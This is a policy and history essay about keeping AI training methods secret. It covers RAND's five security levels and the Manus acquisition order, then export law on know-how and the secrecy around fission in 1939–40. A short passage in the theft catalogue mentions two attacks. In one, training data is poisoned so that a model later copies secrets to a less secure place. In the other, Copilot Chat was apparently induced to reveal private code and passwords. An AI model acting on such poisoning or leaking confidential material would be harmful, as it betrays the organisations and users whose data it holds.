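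## RAND's five security levels for algorithmic insights

A court can act only after a secret has left the company. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI laboratories were about to lose their most valuable methods to Chinese spies and had to secure them first. He admitted that he couldn't fully describe what this would take. RAND's 2026 study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, provides much of the detail. It sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last, and describes how each would change a company's daily work.

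### The argument for a lockdown

Aschenbrenner thought methods needed protection years before weights did, because a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do China little good, but researchers were already developing the methods for far more powerful systems. He described laboratories where thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, background checks barely existed, and a spy could learn a lot at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He wrote that without better security within 12 to 24 months, the United States might irreversibly give away its key breakthroughs.

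He estimated that these secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He also estimated that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.2 each year, with further gains from improvements after training. At 3.2-fold a year, a 10-fold advantage takes two years to build up and a 100-fold advantage takes four, so his estimate of the secrets' worth assumes a long lead.

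Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. But in 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's estimates. He could attribute this to leaked secrets, but one of the methods he singled out, reinforcement learning as the next step after training on text, became public without any known theft. DeepSeek published the main algorithm it used for this four months before his essay appeared, and explained how it trained R1 seven months after. He hardly considers in the essay that a competitor might find a method independently.

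He also believed that companies could keep such secrets if they tried. Perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of a breakthrough, and a company can vet them, separate them from other staff and monitor them. He cited trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though an employee could reveal their secrets in an hour's conversation. The comparison overstates AI companies' chances because trading firms often pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for a year or more, under clauses that California doesn't enforce. Jane Street itself had sued a competitor in April 2024, claiming that two former traders had taken a secret strategy there.

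A later version of the argument concerns unreleased models. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney point out that a company's best models exist for months before the public sees them, and that the company has more reason to keep them to itself as they become more useful for AI research. A thief who steals an internal model catches up with the leaders instead of remaining behind them until the release and after. This version is stronger because competitors can't study or distil an unreleased model, so theft is one of the few quick ways to get it.

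Acharya and Delaney also cite a 2023 breach in which a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

### Attackers from $1,000 to $1 billion

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take their five classes of attacker from RAND's 2024 guidance on protecting weights. The classes describe what an attacker can spend on a single operation.

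| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
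| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The third level groups insiders with criminal syndicates because insiders already have access and cost about as much to defend against, even though they need far less money. The top states can each run more than 100 fourth-level operations a year, but only a handful at the fifth level.

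Protection level 1 should stop the first class of attacker, level 2 the second, and so on. The assurance is weaker at the highest levels. A company at level 4 can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to" stop most top-priority ones. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and also requires suitable protection for the weights. Weights and insights don't need equal protection, so a company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

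Few companies say which security level they meet. Google stated in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2", according to Acharya and Delaney. SL2 is level 2 on the scale for weights and is weak evidence of how well Google protects its methods.

### Forty-four ways to lose an insight

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed remotely, and the researchers later interviewed eight experts at more length. The resulting catalogue has 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain an insight, such as exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights, and six are new:

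- A former employee passes on what they know.
- Someone draws a secret out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation.
- Someone reads a screen over an employee's shoulder.
- An observer outside the building watches or listens, for instance with a telescope or a directional microphone.
- A hidden device inside the building records a meeting.
- An attacker plants material in a model's training data that later makes the model copy secrets to a less secure place.

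The first five work because a person can see, hear or remember an insight. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who looked around for sensitive information found some in 91 percent of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes.

The experts worried most about insights leaking through human contact. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. At a conference, a spy can ask the same questions as a curious colleague. The most valuable ideas can be the easiest to pass on in conversation.

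Several other routes need little skill because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code.

A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may also leak a secret technique by suggesting it to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could get GitHub's Copilot Chat to reveal code and passwords from private projects.

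All this is expert judgement, and RAND didn't test it by trying to steal anything from an AI company. The experts answered yes or no on whether a class of attacker could use each route, and RAND combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that such attacks are common. The group was strong on security but weak on AI research, which only one participant listed as an area of expertise. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them.

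### One question at five levels

The study follows one request through an imaginary company. A training team has found a recipe that needs much less compute than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

With no protection, an employee who wants the recipe asks for it on Slack. A colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read. The employee saves it on her laptop, and nobody can say afterwards how many copies exist.

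At level 1, the company has secure logins, encrypted communications and software that monitors its computers for attacks. Dr. Chen can open the training team's files and read the recipe, as can every other employee and anyone who steals an employee's login.

At level 2, people share sensitive work only with those who need it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, and Dr. Chen gets a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, without the training recipe. The restriction depends mostly on managers' discipline, but an attacker who takes over her account no longer gets the training team's files.

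Formal compartments begin at level 3. Each project has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. If another project requests information from the training team, for example, a researcher on that team writes a cleaned summary and sends it through a logged channel. If the two projects have never exchanged material before, the monitoring system raises an alert. An insider who tried to collect secrets from many projects would leave a record of these requests.

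At level 4, two authorised people must approve the transfer. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr. Chen's copy, and a secure system re-encrypts the summary from the training team's keys to her team's. Any document she bases on it has the same copying restrictions. Even an intruder with full control of her team's servers can't read the training team's files.

At level 5 the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the other one. She sends her question through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers prepare the answer, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then hand it over on a storage device at a fixed place, with two people present, and wipe the device afterwards. A spy now has to break into each building or recruit somebody in each.

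The example shows the drawbacks of secrecy as well as its benefits. From level 2 onwards, someone else decides what Dr. Chen needs to know. If the summary leaves out a detail that matters for her data, she may not realise it. At level 5, each follow-up question goes through the whole procedure again. Teams that can't see one another's failed experiments may also repeat them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that rules against working in more than one top compartment especially hinder AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

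Cleaned summaries work less well for a single idea such as attention, because a useful answer might reveal it.

### What the rules ask of staff

Levels 1 and 2 are cheap and consist mostly of what careful companies already do, such as encrypting laptops, training staff to recognise manipulation, and promptly cutting off access when someone leaves. The experts largely agreed on these measures.

Level 3 starts to interfere with researchers' work. They can't use their own devices or USB drives, have to clear their desks, and undergo random checks. Software limits what they can copy or photograph from a screen. The limits on copying address a method that Linwei Ding allegedly used at Google. According to the indictment that *Situational Awareness* quotes, he avoided immediate detection by pasting material into Apple's Notes app, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

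Level 4 restricts employees' private lives as well as their work. Employees must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and security staff can search them when they leave work. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media for sensitive material. It makes people in powerful positions take holidays, so that a substitute may notice misuse. It gives different people slightly different versions of a secret so that it can trace a leak. Secure buildings have no Wi-Fi, and developers can't use a coding assistant that sends their work to an outside provider.

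Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel further, and may require staff to live on or next to the site. Only people cleared by one country's government may see the most sensitive insights. At an American company, that could exclude many foreign researchers. Some would probably leave with what they know, adding to the number of former employees, whom the experts consider a major risk.

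A company is unlikely to reach the two highest levels alone and may need government help with vetting, secure buildings and information about foreign spies. Aschenbrenner came to the same conclusion. He also reported a security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a very powerful system if it made this its top priority.

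Competition is another obstacle. Aschenbrenner notes that a laboratory that accepts a 10 percent slowdown may lose to one that doesn't, even if the country would be better off if every laboratory accepted it. Acharya and Delaney add that some security work, such as repairing widely used open-source software, helps the whole industry, so each company would rather leave it to others. Both arguments support common rules or public funding, but only if the protection is worth the slowdown and expense.

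The RAND experts agreed that stopping a capable state takes strong, burdensome security measures, but disagreed on whether a particular company's secrets justify them. Some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states.

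### Security and shelf life

Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on how long a method would otherwise stay secret and how much the rules slow research. Suppose a company normally keeps each method secret for three months, and strict rules extend this to six months but slow its research by 10 percent. If its rivals only copy its methods, they slow down too. Its lead grows from three months of progress to 5.4 months, measured at the old pace, so the rules are clearly worthwhile. This is essentially Aschenbrenner's argument that it is better to move at 90 percent speed and keep an edge than to keep none.

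Rivals that do their own research don't slow down. If security keeps each method private for x extra months but slows the company's research by a share s, the company loses s months of progress for every month under the rules. The slowdown has used up the benefit after

t = x / s months

With three extra months, this takes 30 months at a 10 percent slowdown and 12 months at a 25 percent slowdown. Real rivals do some of both, so the actual outcome is between the two cases. Nobody appears to have measured how much level 4 slows an AI laboratory, and the 10 percent is Aschenbrenner's illustration rather than an estimate.

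Independent discovery limits x. If a spy would need two months to get a method and competitors would find it themselves in four, perfect security gains at most two months. OpenAI had its reasoning method to itself for only about four months after announcing o1, which suggests that such short periods are realistic. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how a capability, once demonstrated, tends to get cheaper to reproduce as hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads.

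Level 4 therefore makes most sense before a company reveals what a method can do, the period that concerns Acharya and Delaney. A theft of o1's training method before the announcement could have reduced OpenAI's lead far more than a theft afterwards. Others should also be unlikely to find the method within a year, and few enough people should need it that the rest of the company can work normally. If 30 of 1,000 researchers work under level 4 and lose a quarter of their speed, the company directly loses less than 1 percent of its research. But a method that goes into every new model soon has many more than 30 users, and restricting it then slows all of them.

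For most other methods, level 2 is easy to justify, and level 3 is reasonable for a large training pipeline that an insider would have to copy as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave these judgements to each company. They don't rank insights, estimate the harm from losing any of them, or say which ones a company should protect.

A company also can't wait until it has a valuable method to choose level 4 or 5. Shielded buildings, vetted staff and checked suppliers take a long time to arrange, and construction and official approval alone can take years for level 5. Many methods would be public or obsolete by then, so the company has to pay for the protection before it knows whether it will discover anything that needs it.

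## China's order on Manus and export law for know-how

Strict security protects a company's methods from thieves, but it doesn't stop the owners from selling the company. On 27 April 2026 the Chinese government blocked such a sale by ordering Meta, the owner of Facebook, to give up Manus, an agent company that Chinese founders had started in Beijing and moved to Singapore. That order concerned who may own a company, but China and the United States also have export laws that cover know-how itself, with a large exception for anything public.

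### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong's company Butterfly Effect was set up in Beijing in April 2022, and its engineers there reportedly developed the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case. A related company was set up in Singapore in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025. It is a general-purpose agent that plans a task such as market research, calls the tools it needs and delivers a finished result.

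The product runs on other companies' models. Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, said in March 2025 that it used Anthropic's Claude and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that his team had trained further. Manus's own technology was therefore mostly a scaffold. The company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. Most accounts date the move to mid-2025, shortly after the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* dates it to 2024 and says the reason was access to models that aren't available in China, such as Claude. By December 2025 the company had 105 employees and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

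On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests", as Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that in March the authorities restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. Chambers is more cautious about the restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal*, its source for the story, described guidance rather than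 a formal exit ban, and the ministry said on 2 April that it wasn't aware of the matter.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, issued the one-sentence order, which prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta had already begun to build Manus's technology into its products.

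By 11 June Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus, shut Manus staff out of its internal systems and barred its own employees from using Manus tools, according to the private-company research firm Sacra. In July the Chinese internet company Tencent and some of Manus's original investors were negotiating to buy Manus back for at least $2 billion, China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026) reports. In August the company's *A Note to Our Users* (2026) said Manus would delete data that some users had generated since 29 December, the day it announced the sale. Users could back up the data first.

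By early September Manus was independent again under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). It has since raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* mentions a report that the round could value it at $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid.

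### The law behind a one-sentence order

The NDRC used China's security review of foreign investment, under rules in force since January 2021. The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou explains the process in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A foreign investor must notify the authorities before it takes control of a business in certain fields, which include important information technology, internet services and "key technologies". An investor with less than half the shares still counts as having control if it can materially influence the firm's decisions, staff or technology. The review has up to three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the authorities can extend the last. They can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. They can also make the parties undo a deal that has already closed, and the parties can't appeal any of these decisions.

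It isn't obvious why these rules should apply when an American company buys a Singaporean one, but Chambers suggests a possible rationale. Chinese law covers "indirect" foreign investment in China, and by referring to a project rather than a company, the NDRC could treat the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as parts of one continuous business. On this reading, registering a company abroad doesn't change where its technology comes from.

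The government had considered other laws. O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains why they were less suitable.

| Law | What officials examine | Can they undo a sale? | Role in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Who gains control of a sensitive business | Yes, without giving reasons | Basis of the order |
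| Technology export controls | Whether listed technology leaves China | No | Ministry said it would check, and announced no finding |
| Merger control | Harm to competition | Only with evidence and a published, reasoned decision | Reportedly considered |

The export controls rest on a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. China added some algorithms to it in August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* (2020), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the additions, which include speech synthesis, automatic exam grading, AI interfaces and "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis". Cui Fan, a professor of trade law, told the state news agency that the last two might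 cover TikTok's technology. The additions gave Beijing a say in the sale without naming the company. In January 2026 Cui also called for an investigation of the Manus deal.

But Manus didn't clearly fit any entry. The December 2023 version of the catalogue, which CSET also translated, controls AI interfaces only if they are specialised for Chinese and minority languages. It still lists recommendation algorithms, but its entry on information processing mentions neither agents nor large language models. A revision in July 2025 added battery technology. Zhou thinks that Manus's system architecture and the way it coordinates several models probably raised concerns under export control law. Chambers finds nothing in the public record showing that the catalogue covered them, and the wording of the entries supports Chambers. An export case would also have come late, because the technology left China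 with the team in 2025.

The order doesn't specify what threat the purchase posed, which people, code or data belong to the "project", or whether Manus broke any rule by moving abroad. A founder who wants to sell a similar company can't tell from it how many ties to China are too many.

### What Meta lost

Other developers could already study much of Manus's technology. Within days of its launch, a user had extracted files showing that it ran on Claude with 29 tools, and other programmers had published an imitation called OpenManus. In July 2025 Ji wrote a post about the scaffold. He advised developers to keep the beginning of the prompt unchanged, as Claude Code does, and to store long material in files. He also advised them to leave failed attempts in the context, so that the model is less likely to repeat them, and to have the agent keep rewriting a to-do list, so that its goals stay near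 the end of the context. Ji said his team had rebuilt the scaffold four times, and the post gives readers the team's conclusions but not the experience it gained from that work.

Meta's engineers could learn from more than the post, because they had about five and a half months between the announcement and the separation in June to study the product and talk to the people who built it. Meta can delete data and close accounts, but its engineers still know what they learned. OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling agents, and anyone with access to a strong model can write a scaffold. The order therefore probably kept little existing knowledge from Meta.

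Meta did lose the team's future work, along with the customers and revenue. That may be the larger loss, because Manus has rebuilt its scaffold four times and will probably change it again soon. China's gain is less clear. Chinese investors now have a larger role in Manus, and *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) treats it as a competitor in the Chinese market again. But Manus says it will keep serving users around the world, and the order did not require the staff to return to China or the company to stop publishing what it learns.

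Deterrence is a better argument for the order. A person briefed on Beijing's thinking told the *Financial Times* that there was "a strong intention to stop follow-on deals", according to The Decoder. The next buyer risks spending months integrating a company and then having to give it back. O'Melveny expects fewer such purchases and longer reviews, and suggests that some buyers approach the NDRC before closing. The founders' travel restrictions, even if they were only guidance, are a warning to other founders with family or business in China. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), China's securities regulator tightened its approach around the same time to companies that list abroad through offshore holding companies, which makes another way for investors to cash out less certain.

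Founders can respond by leaving China earlier. A programmer who starts a company in Singapore or California has no Beijing office for the authorities to cite. Investors may also be less deterred by what happened to Manus if the company is now worth $4 billion. The same person told the *Financial Times* that Beijing was building leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, so officials might treat a similar sale differently at another time. The deterrent effect is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the deals that were never attempted.

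### American controls on know-how

American export law deals with know-how more directly than the Manus order does. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover technology as well as goods and software. They define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item. This information can be in a drawing, an email or a conversation, so an engineer can export it by telephone.

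An engineer can also export technology without sending it abroad. If she explains a controlled production process or shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen working in California on a visa, US export regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or people with asylum there. Semiconductor companies regularly apply for licences so that foreign engineers can work with controlled processes.

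A company needs a licence only if the technology is on a control list for the destination country, or if the recipient or intended use is restricted. Most methods for training language models are not on any such list, so an American company can usually explain one to a foreign employee, and often to a foreign firm, without seeking permission. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to control a range of AI technologies, including neural networks. This led to little beyond a narrow rule in January 2020 on software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images.

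The regulations normally don't apply to a listed technology once somebody has published it. Information counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The regulations expressly include posting on a public website, so posting on arXiv counts.

Suppose a laboratory in California has a secret training method, and the government has put methods of this kind on the control list. While the method stays secret, the laboratory needs a licence before it tells a Chinese colleague. If it decides to publish, its researchers can send the manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers, because the regulations treat a text submitted for open publication as published. The laboratory doesn't need the Commerce Department's permission to post the paper on arXiv, and anyone may then read it and discuss it with anyone else. The exemption covers only what the paper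 contains, so sharing unpublished code or settings with the Chinese colleague would still need a licence.

A second exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies even before there is a paper, so a professor can discuss an unfinished experiment with a Chinese doctoral student if the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. Companies can use this exemption too, but they lose it for results they decide to keep proprietary.

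The law therefore gives the government more control over methods that companies are already trying to keep secret than over those they want to publish. Google DeepMind's reported embargo keeps a paper's contents within the scope of the regulations for six more months, though this usually makes no practical difference unless the method is listed. The exemption for published work is a serious gap for a government that wants to preserve a national lead, because publication gives a method to every rival at once. Closing the gap would require the government to approve scientific papers before publication, which would raise constitutional problems.

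### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also introduced the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies from the United States and a group of close allies. The rule didn't apply to published weights. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

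The rule didn't list training methods. A developer would have needed a licence to send a large model's weights to, say, an Indian company, but generally not to explain how it had trained the model. An Indian company with enough chips and skilled engineers might have got more lasting value from the explanation than from the weights.

The threshold would also have become less effective as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in the first year takes

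10^26 / g^t

operations t years later. At the threefold rate in Ho and colleagues' estimate, this is about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, well below the threshold. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 was below it as well. The government could have lowered the threshold as methods improved, but the rule would then have covered a growing number of companies.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

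A bill that Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 would go much further, banning exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China and forbidding American companies to do AI research with Chinese partners. Congress hasn't passed it. The distillation bill of 2026 wouldn't require a licence for a company's own methods, and no American rule of 2026 appears to require one for training methods or scaffolds in general.

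### China's draft of October 2026

China went further than the United States that autumn. On 16 October its ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The public had a month to comment, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once, including exports already under way, and must continue until the final catalogue comes into force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions.

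A company has to register if it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreigner or lets it come under a foreign owner's control. The last case closely resembles the sale of Manus. With this addition, the authorities could learn of such a deal before it closes if the technology is on the list.

The draft covers the weights and source code of products above certain thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a model is restricted if its developer trained it on "important data" and it either has at least 2 trillion weights or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. "Important data" broadly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A developer can't know before release whether its model will rank in the top ten, though it can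 count the weights in advance. Unlike a size limit, the ranking can catch a small model that has become strong through better methods.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the list also includes a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The ban doesn't seem to cover an agent for ordinary office tasks, like Manus, but another entry might require a licence to export it.

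Like American law, the draft leaves out what is already public. The commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that this includes technology developers have released as open source or described in academic papers. The ministry also promised automatic licences upon registration for exports connected with open-source development. That matters to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which built their reputations on open models and detailed reports. Depending on the final wording, a Chinese developer might have to register a new open model above the thresholds before releasing it, whereas an American laboratory can post a new method on arXiv without telling the Commerce Department. Even with an automatic licence, registration would give Chinese officials advance notice of the release and a chance to object.

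## Earlier attempts to keep science secret: fission and cryptography

Export controls mostly stop applying once a method is public, so a government that wants to keep a discovery from rivals has to act before publication. People who think this could work for AI often cite nuclear fission, which American physicists stopped publishing about in 1940. The usual counterexample is cryptography, where outsiders rediscovered methods that British and American agencies had kept secret.

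### Szilard's failed pact

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike further nuclei. Nobody yet knew of an element that could sustain such a reaction, but Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists believed that the chain reaction was unworkable and that secrecy was contrary to science, and they suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from the patent.

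The idea became far more plausible at the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium. Physicists now had to find out whether each split released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes the letter as a proposal to discuss the matter privately among English, French and American physicists. Szilard added that a cable might follow. None came for weeks, so Joliot's group assumed that he had dropped the plan, and published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

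The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi believed scientists had a duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

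Joliot's group refused. Joliot believed in the open exchange of science, and the plan seemed to come from two refugees rather than from someone of Fermi's or Bohr's standing. He and his colleagues expected somebody to break the pact, and they needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). German scientists then wrote to their government about uranium, and George Thomson warned the British government. The paper Szilard had tried to prevent thus helped start official research in both countries.

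A successful pact would have hidden the measurements but not the prospect of a bomb. According to the historical study *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was already common knowledge in 1939 that an extremely destructive bomb had come closer.

### Voluntary censorship from 1940

Szilard next withheld a paper of his own, from February 1940, with calculations on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a Columbia graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. The American government offered no help. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

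They did so within weeks. In June the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Its two authors hadn't seen the connection to bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary plan. Editors would send him papers on fission, and a committee of physicists would decide whether to withhold them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

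The editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but France was now falling to the German army. The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, according to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. By then the committee had little to do, because most physicists had moved to war work.

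British physicists also withheld papers, though less formally. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes a November 1940 letter with which Patrick Blackett, a government adviser, sent the Royal Society four papers on fission for safekeeping. In the letter, he admitted he had forgotten about them for some months.

### Did withholding the graphite result stop Germany?

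The best-known success attributed to this secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

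In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption, and the German project later gave up on graphite. It then depended on heavy water from Norway, but Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this story in *Situational Awareness* to argue for secrecy in AI. He writes that the Germans couldn't correct Bothe's error because Fermi had kept quiet, and that giving up graphite doomed their bomb.

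Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reach a different conclusion from the wartime reports. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs or scatters neutrons as a target area, its cross section. Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through a ball of graphite bricks, a distance L, and calculated the absorption cross section as

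σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section. Bothe and Fermi both used a value for σₛ that was about a fifth too low, so both got too high a figure for absorption. With the modern value, Bothe's graphite comes down from 9.2 to 7.7 thousandths of a barn (the unit for cross sections), and the best American graphite from 5.0 to 4.1. Pure carbon would be at about 3.2.

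Boron caused most of the remaining absorption above 3.2 in the German graphite. One boron atom absorbs as many neutrons as about 240,000 carbon atoms, according to the cross sections Park and colleagues give, so four boron atoms per million would double the absorption. The German graphite contained about seven per million. American manufacturers could use an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Siemens, which made the German graphite, had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable, although he was wrong about carbon itself.

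Fermi's result might still have helped Germany by showing that purer graphite was worth looking for. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, without seeing any American paper. Park and colleagues conclude that the German decision was rational given the materials and the priorities of the war. Decades earlier, Weart accepted that Bothe had made a mistake, but claimed only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. This evidence is too weak to support Aschenbrenner's conclusion that secrecy was decisive.

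Withholding another paper had even less chance of making a difference. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, but in July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed much the same route in a secret report, although he expected the useful product to be neptunium.

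### What the missing papers revealed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American, British and German work on fission had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and began writing to colleagues and officials, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin. In a popular version of the story, Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Stalin responded by promptly starting a bomb programme.

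According to the records, the letter played a smaller role. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, writes that the letter was not decisive, because Soviet agents had been reporting on the British project since September 1941. But the missing articles had also alerted Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence, so he asked his officers abroad to find the laboratories doing uranium research. In September 1942 a State Committee of Defence decree ordered scientists to resume work on fission and report on whether a bomb was possible.

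AI companies still publish so much that one missing topic would be harder to notice than the missing fission papers were. But if a laboratory abruptly stops publishing on a promising method while its staff keep working on it, a competitor might conclude that the work has become secret, as Flyorov did about fission.

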